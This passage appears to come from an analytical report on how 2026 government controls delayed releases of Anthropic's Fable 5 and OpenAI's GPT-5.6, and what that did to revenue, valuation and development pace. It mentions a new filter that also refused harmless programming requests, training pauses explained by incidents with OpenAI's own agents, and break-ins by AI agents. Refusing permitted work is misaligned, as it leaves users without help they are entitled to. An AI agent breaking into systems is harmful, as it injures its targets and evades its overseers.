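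In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so this prediction was never tested. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't do these things.

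Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, after 14 days. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refused harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model. Users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, so for them part of the restriction lasted beyond the 19 days.

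Unusually, the order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. Any who relied on AI for their research had to use older models for almost three weeks, which could have slowed work on the next generation. Anthropic has not published an estimate of any lost work, and it has not mentioned any interruption to training in its statements about the order.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It could have used the gap to win over Anthropic's customers, but the government asked it to limit access too, and OpenAI said it was therefore starting with a small group of trusted partners.

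*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, gives the dates. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. The request therefore delayed the public release by at least 12 days. The effect on the release date is unusually clear because OpenAI stated publicly what it would have done without the request, which few companies have done for any governance measure. The request had no known effect on training, and OpenAI had already finished the model.

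The think tank argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the request came only two weeks after the export controls. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach general release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A single binding order may therefore have made later requests more effective.

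Anthropic lost less ground than it might have because its newest model and OpenAI's were both under government limits for the last few days of June. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, and anyone who wanted GPT-5.6 had to wait until after Fable 5 returned. If the government had restricted only Anthropic, OpenAI would have had the market for the newest models largely to itself.

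Chinese developers faced no such limits, and other governments noticed how easily Washington could cut off access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. If these worries lead to new European models, American release controls could add a competitor, but that would take years.

### Revenue and valuation after the withdrawal

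Anthropic's revenue kept growing. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*, and $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September, according to news reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $17 billion, slightly more than in the whole first half.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed and that it returned to an operating loss. Some customers may have left in June because they no longer trusted the supply. But third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier, and no company can sustain such growth for long. GPT-5.6 also gave customers a new alternative in July.

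The direct loss was probably too small to detect in these accounts. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, or $1.7 billion over 19 days. If Fable 5 would have raised that by 10%, a figure used only for illustration, its absence cost around $170 million, or about 1% of third-quarter revenue. Daily revenue in June was probably above the first-half average.

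The Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before it was withdrawn, too short a time to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would be a harder test.

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so there was no market price to study. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, updated its financial model of Anthropic during the ban and again afterwards. Its median estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic estimate for the value 90 days ahead rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion when the ban ended, still below its earlier level. On these estimates, the withdrawal mainly made a bad outcome look more likely. But they are one forecaster's judgement, and investors might have disagreed.

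Cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." Anthropic's record share sale followed within five months, so any concern investors had about that risk did not deter them for long.

The rules remained unclear, however. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished its framework for testing new models in August but decided not to publish it. Participating companies can see it, but an investor or a startup can't tell which tests a future model must pass. This uncertainty probably deters frontier developers less than it deters others.

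Anthropic asked for a more predictable and transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases, with the same rules for every frontier developer. That would suit Anthropic, which had just been singled out, and it could also slow releases more often than the government's improvised approach has.

### Delays compared with the measured pace

The table compares the known delays. "None known" means that neither the company nor the press has reported one.

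| Case | Training | Public release | Use inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | none known | about a year | safety research continued |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | none known | about 3 weeks | none known |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | none known | about 2 months, until Fable 5 | none known |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | none known | 19 days | foreign staff barred |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | none known | at least 12 days | none known |
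| Anthropic's plan, November 2026 | at least 6 weeks | general releases of new frontier models paused | 14 days without use in research on better models |

Most of these measures delayed only releases. OpenAI's two training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 are not included here because incidents with its own agents explain them better than any commitment does.

The best independent evidence on pace comes from METR, which estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

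Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to check, such as making a program pass a set of tests. Models may be improving more slowly at work where someone first has to decide what to do. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up.

METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss also suggests that development has not slowed. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, with the improvement in perplexity rising from about 2% a year to about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so it does not capture everything a model can do, and a seven-fold faster fall in loss does not mean that AI became useful seven times as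 fast.

Release controls did not prevent this acceleration. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of the year, and Anthropic could keep training new models during that time. Even a complete halt for that long would have had a small effect compared with a doubling of speed.

### Why the acceleration does not implicate governance

AI development sped up while governments and companies announced more safety measures. Someone could conclude that the measures caused the speedup, perhaps by making investors more confident or developers more afraid of falling behind.

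Stronger models often led to new rules, so AI capabilities and the number of rules would have increased together even if the rules had no effect on the speed of development. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which showed how good AI had become at hacking. The Accord followed a series of break-ins by AI agents.

The dates also fit badly. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, months before the June withdrawal, the September calls to slow down and the Accord. The Delhi summit took place around then, but the models OpenAI finished in those months came from research and computing power it had organised much earlier.

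METR's comparison does not separate a period with governance from one without, because its earlier period, which began in March 2024, includes the Seoul commitments, the start of the EU AI Act and the Paris summit. If announcements like these drove progress, they should already have done so during that period.

The use of AI in AI research is a more direct explanation for faster development, and it doesn't depend on announcements. A better model writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments for its successor. More computing power also speeds up development.

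The figures can't rule out that governance slowed developers down or sped them up. Suppose Anthropic's pace would have risen to 2.2 times its earlier level without any safety measures, but only doubled with them. The measures would have slowed the company by 9%, yet METR would still have measured a doubling. If the pace without them would instead have been 1.8 times the earlier level, the same doubling would mean that the measures sped the company up by 11%.

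Comparing developers under different rules would help, but the Accord's signatories include most of the leading American developers, which would probably progress differently from the rest anyway. Records from inside the companies would be more useful. The auditors due by 31 December could record each training run's planned and actual start dates, the reason for any change, and how long researchers had to work without the newest model. The Accord does not require the companies to publish such records.
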